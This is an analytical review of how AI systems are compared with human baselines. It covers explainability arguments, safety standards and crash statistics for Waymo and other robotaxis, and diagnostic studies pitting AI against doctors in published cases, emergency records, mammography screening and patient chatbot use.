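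Society accepts the reasons human decision-makers give because they are usually enough for practical purposes, such as deciding whether to appeal. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the equivalent from an algorithm, such as a list of the factors that counted most or a statement of what would have changed the result. They see no general need to reveal the program's inner workings.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that AI decisions sometimes need a different kind of explanation from human ones. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave the stability software the wrong angle for the plane and the software pushed the nose down. Investigators most needed to know that the designers had made the software depend heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, as you might explain a pilot's mistake,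 leaves this out. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some systems have no reasons that a person could understand. A program that picks out photographs of dogs may rely on a mathematical combination of pixel values that doesn't match any recognisable part of a dog.

Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. They disagree about whether algorithms can be more transparent than people. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that they can. Günther and Kasirzadeh do argue this, because engineers can inspect and change a program's design, which nobody can do with a brain. If they are right, the principle both sides accept requires more transparency from algorithms than from people, and this is not unfair.

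Much of the disagreement disappears once you ask who needs the explanation. A defendant who has lost a bail hearing needs the kind that Zerilli and colleagues describe, while a crash investigator needs access to the system's design. Neither needs the full explanation that the House of Lords committee wanted before a system goes into use. So Günther and Kasirzadeh have a strong case for giving investigators access to the design, but a much weaker one for banning every system that nobody fully understands. They accept that the stricter demand may have to give way when it would keep a very useful system from being used.

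In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what to fear from them. AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change fast. A biased person will stay biased in familiar ways, whereas an AI system may develop new biases and new ways to hide them. Hill says that if a new kind of human changed as quickly, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either, so he is applying the same standard to humans and AI.

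This is the most convincing defence of stricter treatment, but it applies only to some AI, and not to a bail score that anyone could work out on paper. Human judgement is also less uniform than Hill suggests, since the underwriters Kahneman studied differed widely on the same cases.

### Beating people as a minimum

Between the two camps is the view that an AI system must at least match the human baseline and must then meet other conditions too. Koopman holds it about driverless cars. Engineers say that a car has a positive risk balance when it does no more harm than human drivers would, and a German government ethics commission made this a requirement for licensing in 2017. Koopman calls it "table stakes", the least a company must put down to join the game. His full list of conditions is:

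- no more harm overall than comparable cars with human drivers
- the ability to avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver
- no substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users
- no unrepaired defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would break them
- no behaviour that could cost a person their driving licence
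- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no increase in the danger of travel as a whole, for example by drawing passengers away from buses

Koopman requires a car to meet every condition. Doing very well on one can't make up for failing another, just as plenty of air doesn't help someone without water. He takes this approach from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who used the term "satisficing" for setting a level that is good enough and accepting whatever reaches it. Koopman doesn't want perfection, and he says there is no reason to hold back a car that has met all the conditions, so Bloom's complaint about people who compare machines with perfection doesn't apply to him.

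Several modest conditions can still add up to a very demanding one. Suppose regulators had a test for each of the eight conditions, and each test wrongly failed a good car one time in ten. If the mistakes were independent, a car that deserved to pass all eight would fail at least one test 57% of the time.

The best reply to Koopman is Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by an advocate of driving automation who is quite sympathetic to him. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo's defenders said a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. By Koopman's standard that isn't enough, because a careful driver who saw double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the pavement would have slowed down before anyone ran out.

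The essay raises several problems with this standard. After a crash, courts judge whether a professional driver acted reasonably, but a machine needs instructions beforehand, and without them every crash will seem to prove that the car should have been more careful. Explanations that regulators demand after crashes could also become rules, until companies run their cars only on wide, empty streets after midnight. Most seriously, people keep driving while the cars wait to meet a higher standard, which is the harm Kalra and Groves warned about. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* likewise argues that the remaining problems can't excuse delay once a company has a record like Waymo's.

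Changing Lanes responds that this last argument would justify any system that beat the average driver, however it behaved around children, and that few people would accept that. Bloom probably would, at least until a better system came along, and Koopman himself concedes that meeting his other conditions may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. The number of lives lost to delay depends on how much driving each condition postpones. Requiring self-driving cars to slow down near schools at drop-off time would postpone almost none, while keeping them all off the road until they drive like professionals everywhere could lead to a great many deaths.

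The essay's own proposal is close to the less burdensome of these options. Regulators would set definite rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones and building sites. Elsewhere they would require full disclosure of what the car detected and how it responded, and would commit beforehand not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault. Koopman would get most of what he wants around schools with a small part of the burden. The proposal leaves his worry about bus passengers to transport policy, which is probably the right place for it, because car makers don't control how well a city runs its buses.

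## Driverless cars against human drivers

Koopman's first condition, that a driverless car should do no more harm overall than people driving comparable cars, can now be tested fairly well. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how far they drive. Police forces record human drivers' crashes in the same cities. Few other AI systems have records this good to compare with human ones.

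### How the insurers' institute counted crashes

The most useful study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies and people report crashes under different rules. A federal order made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Most drivers have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those.

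The researchers dealt with this in five steps:

1. They took 1,692 federal reports and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. General Motors and Cruise, for example, had each reported every Cruise crash.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, that took place while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description. That left 736.
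3. They read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To avoid flattering the cars, they treated every maybe as a yes, which made 159 police-reportable crashes.
4. They kept only Waymo's, because no other company published the mileage needed to work out a rate. Waymo had 89 of the 159, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car.
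5. For the human side, they counted police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, left out freeways because driverless Waymos didn't use them at the time, and divided by official estimates of miles driven.

Waymo had 64 crashes over 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

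| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

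We can learn almost nothing from Austin, where Waymo had two crashes and would have had 1.9 at the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo kept roughly to the city itself, but the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. If the city's dense streets are more dangerous than the suburbs, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

The overall human rate also gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where people drive a great deal and Waymo had hardly started, but correcting for this makes little difference. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

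Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that 89 crashes are too few to compare with more than 24 million human ones. That would be a problem if the difference were small, but human drivers would have had about 200 crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 200 and 64.

The weakest step is sorting the crashes by severity, because it depends on judgement. The researchers set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor to report. Waymo would be no better than people only if nearly half of those, 139, were crashes that people do report.

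The researchers' own check suggests a smaller error. Federal records mentioned the police in 68% of the incidents they had marked as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they had marked as too minor. They concluded that, if anything, they had counted too many crashes against the cars. But the minor incidents were by far the largest group, so 16% of them is a large number. If police involvement alone decided what counted, and Waymo's cars followed the overall pattern, Waymo would have had about 83 crashes instead of 64. The gap would still be large, at 59%, and officers may well turn up for a stranded robotaxi when they wouldn't for an ordinary car.

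The study is only partly independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage data and wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of methods for studies like this one.

### What is wrong with the federal records

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but that the present data-collection system can't keep track of a large expansion. The federal government set up the system mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. Companies redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions, and sometimes the whole text. The records also don't show who or what was driving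 at the moment of impact, and they use a different injury scale from the police.

Teoh and colleagues want one main record per crash, the injury scale that police use, and compulsory mileage reports by month, place and type of operation. They say reading every description by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

The government also raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports about 57 Waymo crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall probably comes from the new threshold. By the institute's count, which applies one standard throughout, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024.

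### If half of human crashes go unreported

About half of all crashes in the United States, and a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. The researchers already allowed for this when they removed Waymo's minor crashes. Doubling the human rate to 8.12 per million miles, and concluding that Waymo had 84% fewer crashes, would therefore correct for unreported crashes twice.

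Anyone who counts every human crash must also count every Waymo crash. All 372 driverless Waymo incidents come to 7.45 per million miles, only 8% below the doubled human rate.

| What the comparison counts | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that people report, on both sides | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Reportable crashes for Waymo, all crashes for people | 1.28 | 8.12 | 84% fewer |
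| All crashes, on both sides | 7.45 | 8.12 | 8% fewer |

The 8% figure is much too harsh on Waymo, whose sensors pick up contacts that a person would never notice, let alone mention in a survey. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported up to June 2026, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. We don't know how much better Waymo is at avoiding scrapes, but it hardly matters. People report injuries more reliably, and the institute found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo against 1.49 for people, a reduction of 81%.

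### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from about 220 million for the safety figure that Slotkin used. Waymo says its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than the average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That works out at about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo still had.

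To build its human baseline, Waymo takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common on dense streets. It also raises the number of human injury crashes, because it assumes that people don't report 32% of them.

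Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the allowance to airbag crashes or serious injuries, where its advantage is as large or larger.

The choice of streets makes a much bigger difference. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Unreported injuries account for only a small part of that fivefold gap, so most of the rest must come from which streets the analysts included and how they matched crashes with miles. Anyone who quotes a human crash rate for San Francisco should therefore specify the baseline.

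The two studies found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, although they counted injuries differently. Waymo included even slight injuries for both its cars and human drivers, while the institute left out most slight injuries for both. Comparing Waymo's broad count for its own cars with the institute's narrow count for human drivers would give a reduction of only 55%.

Waymo's employees wrote the papers behind its method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, covered the first 7.1 million miles, and every author gave a Waymo address. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million. Both were peer-reviewed, but reviewers check a method and don't usually recount the crashes. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the federal report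 numbers, so others can recount them. The journalists at Understanding AI have done so and occasionally found errors.

### Zipper's doubts

In January 2026, six months before the institute's study, Zipper concluded in a Bloomberg article that we didn't yet know whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered him soon afterwards.

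They disagreed most sharply about deaths. At that point Waymo had driven 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, or one per 63.5 million miles. Zipper quoted Matthew Raifman, a traffic-safety researcher at Berkeley, who said this was worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. When two cars collide and one person dies, the human figure counts one death against the miles of both cars, while the Waymo figure counts the whole crash against Waymo's miles. The Argument calculated that a human driver is involved in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly better. Koopman's method divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo a share of 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

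None of these figures can carry much weight. At the human rate Waymo would have been in 2.3 fatal crashes, and it was in two. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider. Zipper is right that nobody can say from the road record whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile, and Waymo says so itself. It doesn't follow that nobody knows whether they crash less, because crashes are far more common than deaths. In the institute's data, human drivers had about 180 police-reported crashes for every fatal one. (Later, in August 2026, a Waymo was among the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas, and again it did not appear to be at fault.)

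Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that researchers didn't have the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone could download Waymo's crash data, but conceded that a comparison would be more credible if somebody else did it. The institute's study has since addressed much of that objection, though outsiders still can't check the mileage.

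Koopman estimated that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, while an ordinary taxi always has a driver and has a passenger half the time. The robotaxi therefore has on average a third as many people on board who could be injured, which lowers its injury figures however well it drives. Teoh and colleagues confirmed that many robotaxis are empty, finding nobody on board 31 of the 64 Waymos in the crashes they studied. But airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. An empty car is also no less dangerous to pedestrians.

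Zipper's remaining points are about whether the record will last:

- **Software.** Koopman and Liu doubt that miles driven with old software say much about the next version. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. That would throw away a lot of evidence, but separate figures for each version would show whether an update had made the cars worse.
- **Remote helpers.** Staff in call centres help cars that get stuck, and Waymo doesn't say how often. They are part of the system that produced the low crash rate, so they don't make the rate wrong. They do make it uncertain whether the rate would survive a much larger fleet with fewer helpers per car, or an emergency in which hundreds of cars ask for help at once.
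- **Roads.** Liu objected that Waymo had mostly driven on slow streets. The Argument answered that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, which is a good reply about those streets and no reply about faster roads.

Freeways have since become the clearest case of a safety record that doesn't transfer to different driving conditions. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from every freeway in the state in November 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. The regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", but Waymo's surface-street service continues. A city official could reasonably trust the cars on ordinary streets but not on freeways.

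Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency services. If a patient dies because a stalled robotaxi held up an ambulance, the death won't appear in any of the figures above. There is no good count of how often robotaxis, or cars badly parked by people, cause such delays.

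### Tesla and the other companies

The Argument's best complaint is that Zipper switched between "robotaxis" and Waymo. A city or state has to decide about one company's cars, not robotaxis in general, and evidence about Waymo is not evidence about other companies' cars.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a person in each car. By late July 2026 its cars had driven about 380,000 miles without one, according to Electrek. At the institute's rate for human drivers in Austin, people would have had 1.3 police-reportable crashes on average over that distance, with about a 27% chance of having none. So a record of zero, one or two crashes would not have shown whether Tesla's cars were safer or less safe than human drivers.

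Tesla's cars also lack the lidar that Waymo's use to measure distances with lasers. Federal regulators are investigating whether Tesla properly certified its new Cybercab. The record of the driver-assistance systems Tesla sells to the public can't show how safe its driverless cars are, because those systems need an alert human driver and their crash rate measures the person and the software together.

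Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes before the company stopped running them in 2023. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main cause of nine, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo. But Cruise published no comparable mileage, so nobody can tell from these records whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's or than human drivers.

### Which human driver?

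All the figures so far use an average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people really drive rather than how well they could. It is the right baseline for a city that wants to know how its crash numbers will change if robotaxis replace a random selection of human driving.

A sober and attentive driver sets a higher standard than the average driver, and one that matters more to a careful person deciding whether to get into a driverless car. Nobody has a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But to match Waymo on police-reportable crashes, they would have to crash 68% less than average. The median American in Shariff and colleagues' survey believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A driver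 that good would roughly match Waymo, but far fewer people drive that well than think they do.

Koopman and Widen worried that driverless cars might look safer only because they are new and have modern safety equipment. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re checked this using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with human drivers. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference, although a study independent of both companies would be better.

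Taxi and ride-hail drivers may be the fairest comparison, since a passenger who doesn't take a robotaxi will often take an Uber. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes. These drivers might be better than average because they have more practice, or worse because they work long hours and look at an app while driving.

The choice of human baseline also affects whether to count crashes per vehicle mile or per passenger mile. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, reports in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger in the car. If someone gives up a private car for a robotaxi, each mile they travel therefore takes about two miles of driving. If that share held for the institute's data too, Waymo would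 have about 2.56 police-reportable crashes per million passenger miles, against 4.06 for someone driving themselves, which is 37% fewer instead of 68%. Compared with a taxi driver, who also drives many miles without a passenger, the reduction would stay much closer to 68%.

Britain has chosen a legal standard instead of a statistical one. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British courts already use almost the same phrase to decide whether somebody drove carelessly, so lawyers know how to apply it, but only to one person's conduct after the event. It would be hard to attach a crash rate to the phrase, because even good drivers aren't careful and competent all the time. A regulator could use it to judge how a car behaves in particular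 situations, but would still need to compare driverless cars with the average driver to find out whether the roads had become safer.

### The child in Santa Monica

The January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child near a school, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that, according to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so the hit at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared the child a serious injury.

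The modelled human, though, starts in the same place as the Waymo and at the same speed, so the comparison is about who brakes sooner once the child appears. It leaves out the car's approach speed, and so falls short of Koopman's standard.

A rough calculation suggests that this mattered a great deal. Over a given distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever its starting speed. Here it took off 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 16. So if the Waymo had begun braking at the same spot at just under 16 mph, it would have stopped before it reached the child. This is hindsight, and it assumes that the braking was steady and that the child would have been in the same place. Many human drivers also go past schools faster than 17 mph.

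Waymo therefore probably did better than the average driver would have and, according to its own model, better than an attentive driver who reached the same spot at the same speed. It may have done worse than a careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, has opened an inquiry that could test both the model and the choice of speed.

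### Data that would settle the question

Further evidence is unlikely to overturn Waymo's result against the average driver on city streets. Other questions are still open, and better records would answer most of them. Regulators could require every company to report its monthly mileage by place, road type, software version and whether anyone was on board, along with each time a remote helper stepped in. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for Tesla as easily as for Waymo and notice when an update made a fleet less safe. Evidence about deaths will require far more driving than any company has done.

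Attentive drivers call for a different method because police records can't be used to identify them. Liu suggested controlled experiments. On a test track or in a simulator, researchers could put sober volunteers and driverless cars through the same situations, including a street outside a school when classes end, and score how fast they approach and how hard they brake.

The comparison with taxi drivers may be the easiest to arrange. In Austin, Uber's app has sent customers both Waymo cars and human drivers. If it assigned them at random to trips that either could make, the two groups would face the same streets, hours and weather, conditions that neither Waymo nor the institute could fully match. Over ten million miles each, the human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes if they crashed as often as other drivers in Austin, and Waymo's cars would have about three if the institute's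 figure held. Waymo's cars in Austin had already covered 21 million miles by June 2026.

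## Medical AI against doctors

Analysts could compare Waymo with human drivers because the police record crashes for both. Nobody keeps a similar record of doctors' mistakes, so researchers who want a human baseline in medicine usually have to test doctors, and the result depends heavily on how they design the test.

### What makes a human baseline fair

Claims that machines had outperformed people at reading were common before people began asking chatbots for diagnoses. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests on which the best systems beat people at six of ten tasks. The systems had answered every question, while people had answered only a sample, as little as 3% of the questions on one task. On another task, people earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which was unlikely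 to motivate their best work.

In a 2025 paper on human baselines, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed how researchers choose and test the people they compare with AI. According to the summary in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the common faults are testing small groups of whoever was easy to recruit, giving people and models different questions, and not reporting how uncertain the scores are.

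A fair medical baseline therefore needs enough doctors of the kind who would otherwise make the decision, working with their usual tools and a realistic amount of time. They should see the same cases as the machine, in roughly the mix that occurs in practice. Researchers can't always manage all of this, but they can disclose what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, tells developers to publish the number of participants, how they recruited them, their qualifications and resources, and how the human test differed from the machine's.

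### Microsoft's test on published cases

The best-known claim that AI beats doctors at diagnosis comes from Microsoft. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a test that works like this:

1. A doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs.
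2. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests. A language model that holds the full case file releases each finding only on request, and makes up a plausible result for any test missing from the published case.
3. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model marks it out of five against the published answer, and a four or five counts as correct.

Microsoft's own system, which it calls a diagnostic orchestrator, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system got 80% of the cases right while spending less on tests than the human doctors did. In its most expensive setting, it got 85.5% right. The 21 human doctors averaged 20%, and the best of them got 41%.

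Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to a specialist and isn't normally expected to name the cancer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a whole hospital team would be a better comparison. They also told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are published online and a search might have turned up the answer. That was a sensible precaution, but it made the baseline a doctor who can't look anything up online.

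The ban probably matters less than it seems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Ethan Goh and colleagues let doctors use their normal digital references on difficult written cases. The doctors' median score was 74%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 working alone.

The choice of cases matters more, because journals publish cases that are hard and instructive, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had something trivial. The test therefore can't show how often the orchestrator would diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a cold. The doctors got about 80% of these cases wrong, but Sánchez quotes an estimate that diagnostic errors in ordinary American outpatient care affect about 5% of adults a year, or 12 million people. Part of a family doctor's skill is knowing that most patients don't have anything rare, and the test doesn't measure that skill.

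The orchestrator's claimed lead on these puzzles also seems to have shrunk, though it is still large. The 2025 draft put its accuracy at four times the doctors'. The work has since passed peer review, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) puts the figure at more than twice. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the system's score as 83%. If that is between two and three times the doctors' score, the doctors got between 28% and 41%, well above the 20% in the draft.

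### Real emergency patients, on paper

In a study published in Science in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the emergency-department records of real patients whom the hospital had already treated. The model did better overall than two experienced physicians working from the same information, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports the results for 76 patients. When the patients first arrived, the model got 67% of the diagnoses right and the doctors 50% to 55%. With more detailed records, the model got 82% right and the doctors 70% to 79%.

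This comparison is much fairer than Microsoft's because it uses ordinary emergency patients rather than journal puzzles. But on arrival, the model was right for 51 of the 76 patients (67%) and the better doctor for 42 (55%), a lead of only about nine patients. With fuller records, the lead was two or three patients, which could easily be luck. Two doctors are also too few to represent a profession.

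The model read only text. Nurses and doctors had already examined the patients, chosen what mattered and written it down, so the model did the same limited job as the formulas in Meehl's review. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that it would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. But the model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models are considerably more capable, so AI may well do better with the same records now.

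### The Swedish mammogram trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest, with the software's help in spotting cancers.

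The human baseline in this trial is normal practice in a working screening programme, with its usual equipment and an almost entirely healthy population. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% less reading.

A programme could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan and before the next one is due. They are the closest thing screening has to a count of uncaught errors, although not all of them are errors. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists overlook some, but others grow quickly after the scan or don't show up on a mammogram at all.

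*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers' preset aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result only just does so. It is good evidence that AI support doesn't make screening much worse, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces missed cancers.

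The two groups contained 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so the rates translate into roughly these numbers of cancers:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 339 | 264 |
| Found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 421 | 357 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 74% |

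Radiologists using AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of tumours. Most of the 64 or so extra cancers in the AI group were therefore probably tumours that would otherwise have surfaced after the trial stopped counting, or never. Finding a cancer years early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have troubled her, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery.

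There are signs that early detection explains more of the difference. Most of the additional tumours were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats as a sign of real benefit. Screening also caught a larger share of invasive cancers, though not of in-situ cancers, which are contained and often never spread. But the researchers didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows yet whether AI support saves lives.

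MASAI shows that one radiologist with the software can replace two on most scans without an obvious loss, which is very useful for a country short of radiologists. It doesn't show that AI beats radiologists either, because a radiologist read every scan in both groups.

### When the public asks a chatbot

The Boston model got its facts from professionals. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when members of the public supply the facts. In their randomised study, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, people who used chatbots to make medical decisions did worse than the models did alone. Heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* notes that such models get near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge.

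Bean's team read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or wrong information back. The researchers concluded that language models aren't ready for direct patient care, and that neither the usual tests nor simulated conversations would have revealed the problem. Microsoft's test couldn't have revealed it because the model playing the patient answers every question accurately and in clinical language, while a real patient may not mention new tablets unless asked.

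Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors. Bloom's complaint that chatbot studies lack a doctor for comparison applies to Bean's study, which can't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same people. Doctors are trained to keep asking questions, so they probably would have done better, but a chatbot could learn to keep asking too. Someone with a worrying rash at night may also have to choose between a chatbot and a search engine because no doctor is available.

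### Doctor, AI, or doctor with AI

Hospitals can usually give doctors an AI system instead of choosing between the two. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that researchers should test doctors and AI together before a system goes into use, and treat tests of AI alone as a quick first check.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. One plausible reason is that a team does well only if the person knows when to overrule the AI, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task.

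In Goh's trial, 50 doctors had their usual references, and half of them also had GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it, although they could have scored about 92% by copying its answers. Perhaps they asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

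| Task and measure | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh's written cases, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Microsoft's journal cases, correct diagnoses (2025 draft) | 20% | Not tested | 80% to 85.5% |
| Boston emergency records on arrival, correct diagnoses | 50% to 55% | Not tested | 67% |
| Swedish mammograms, share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% | Not tested |
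| Colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |

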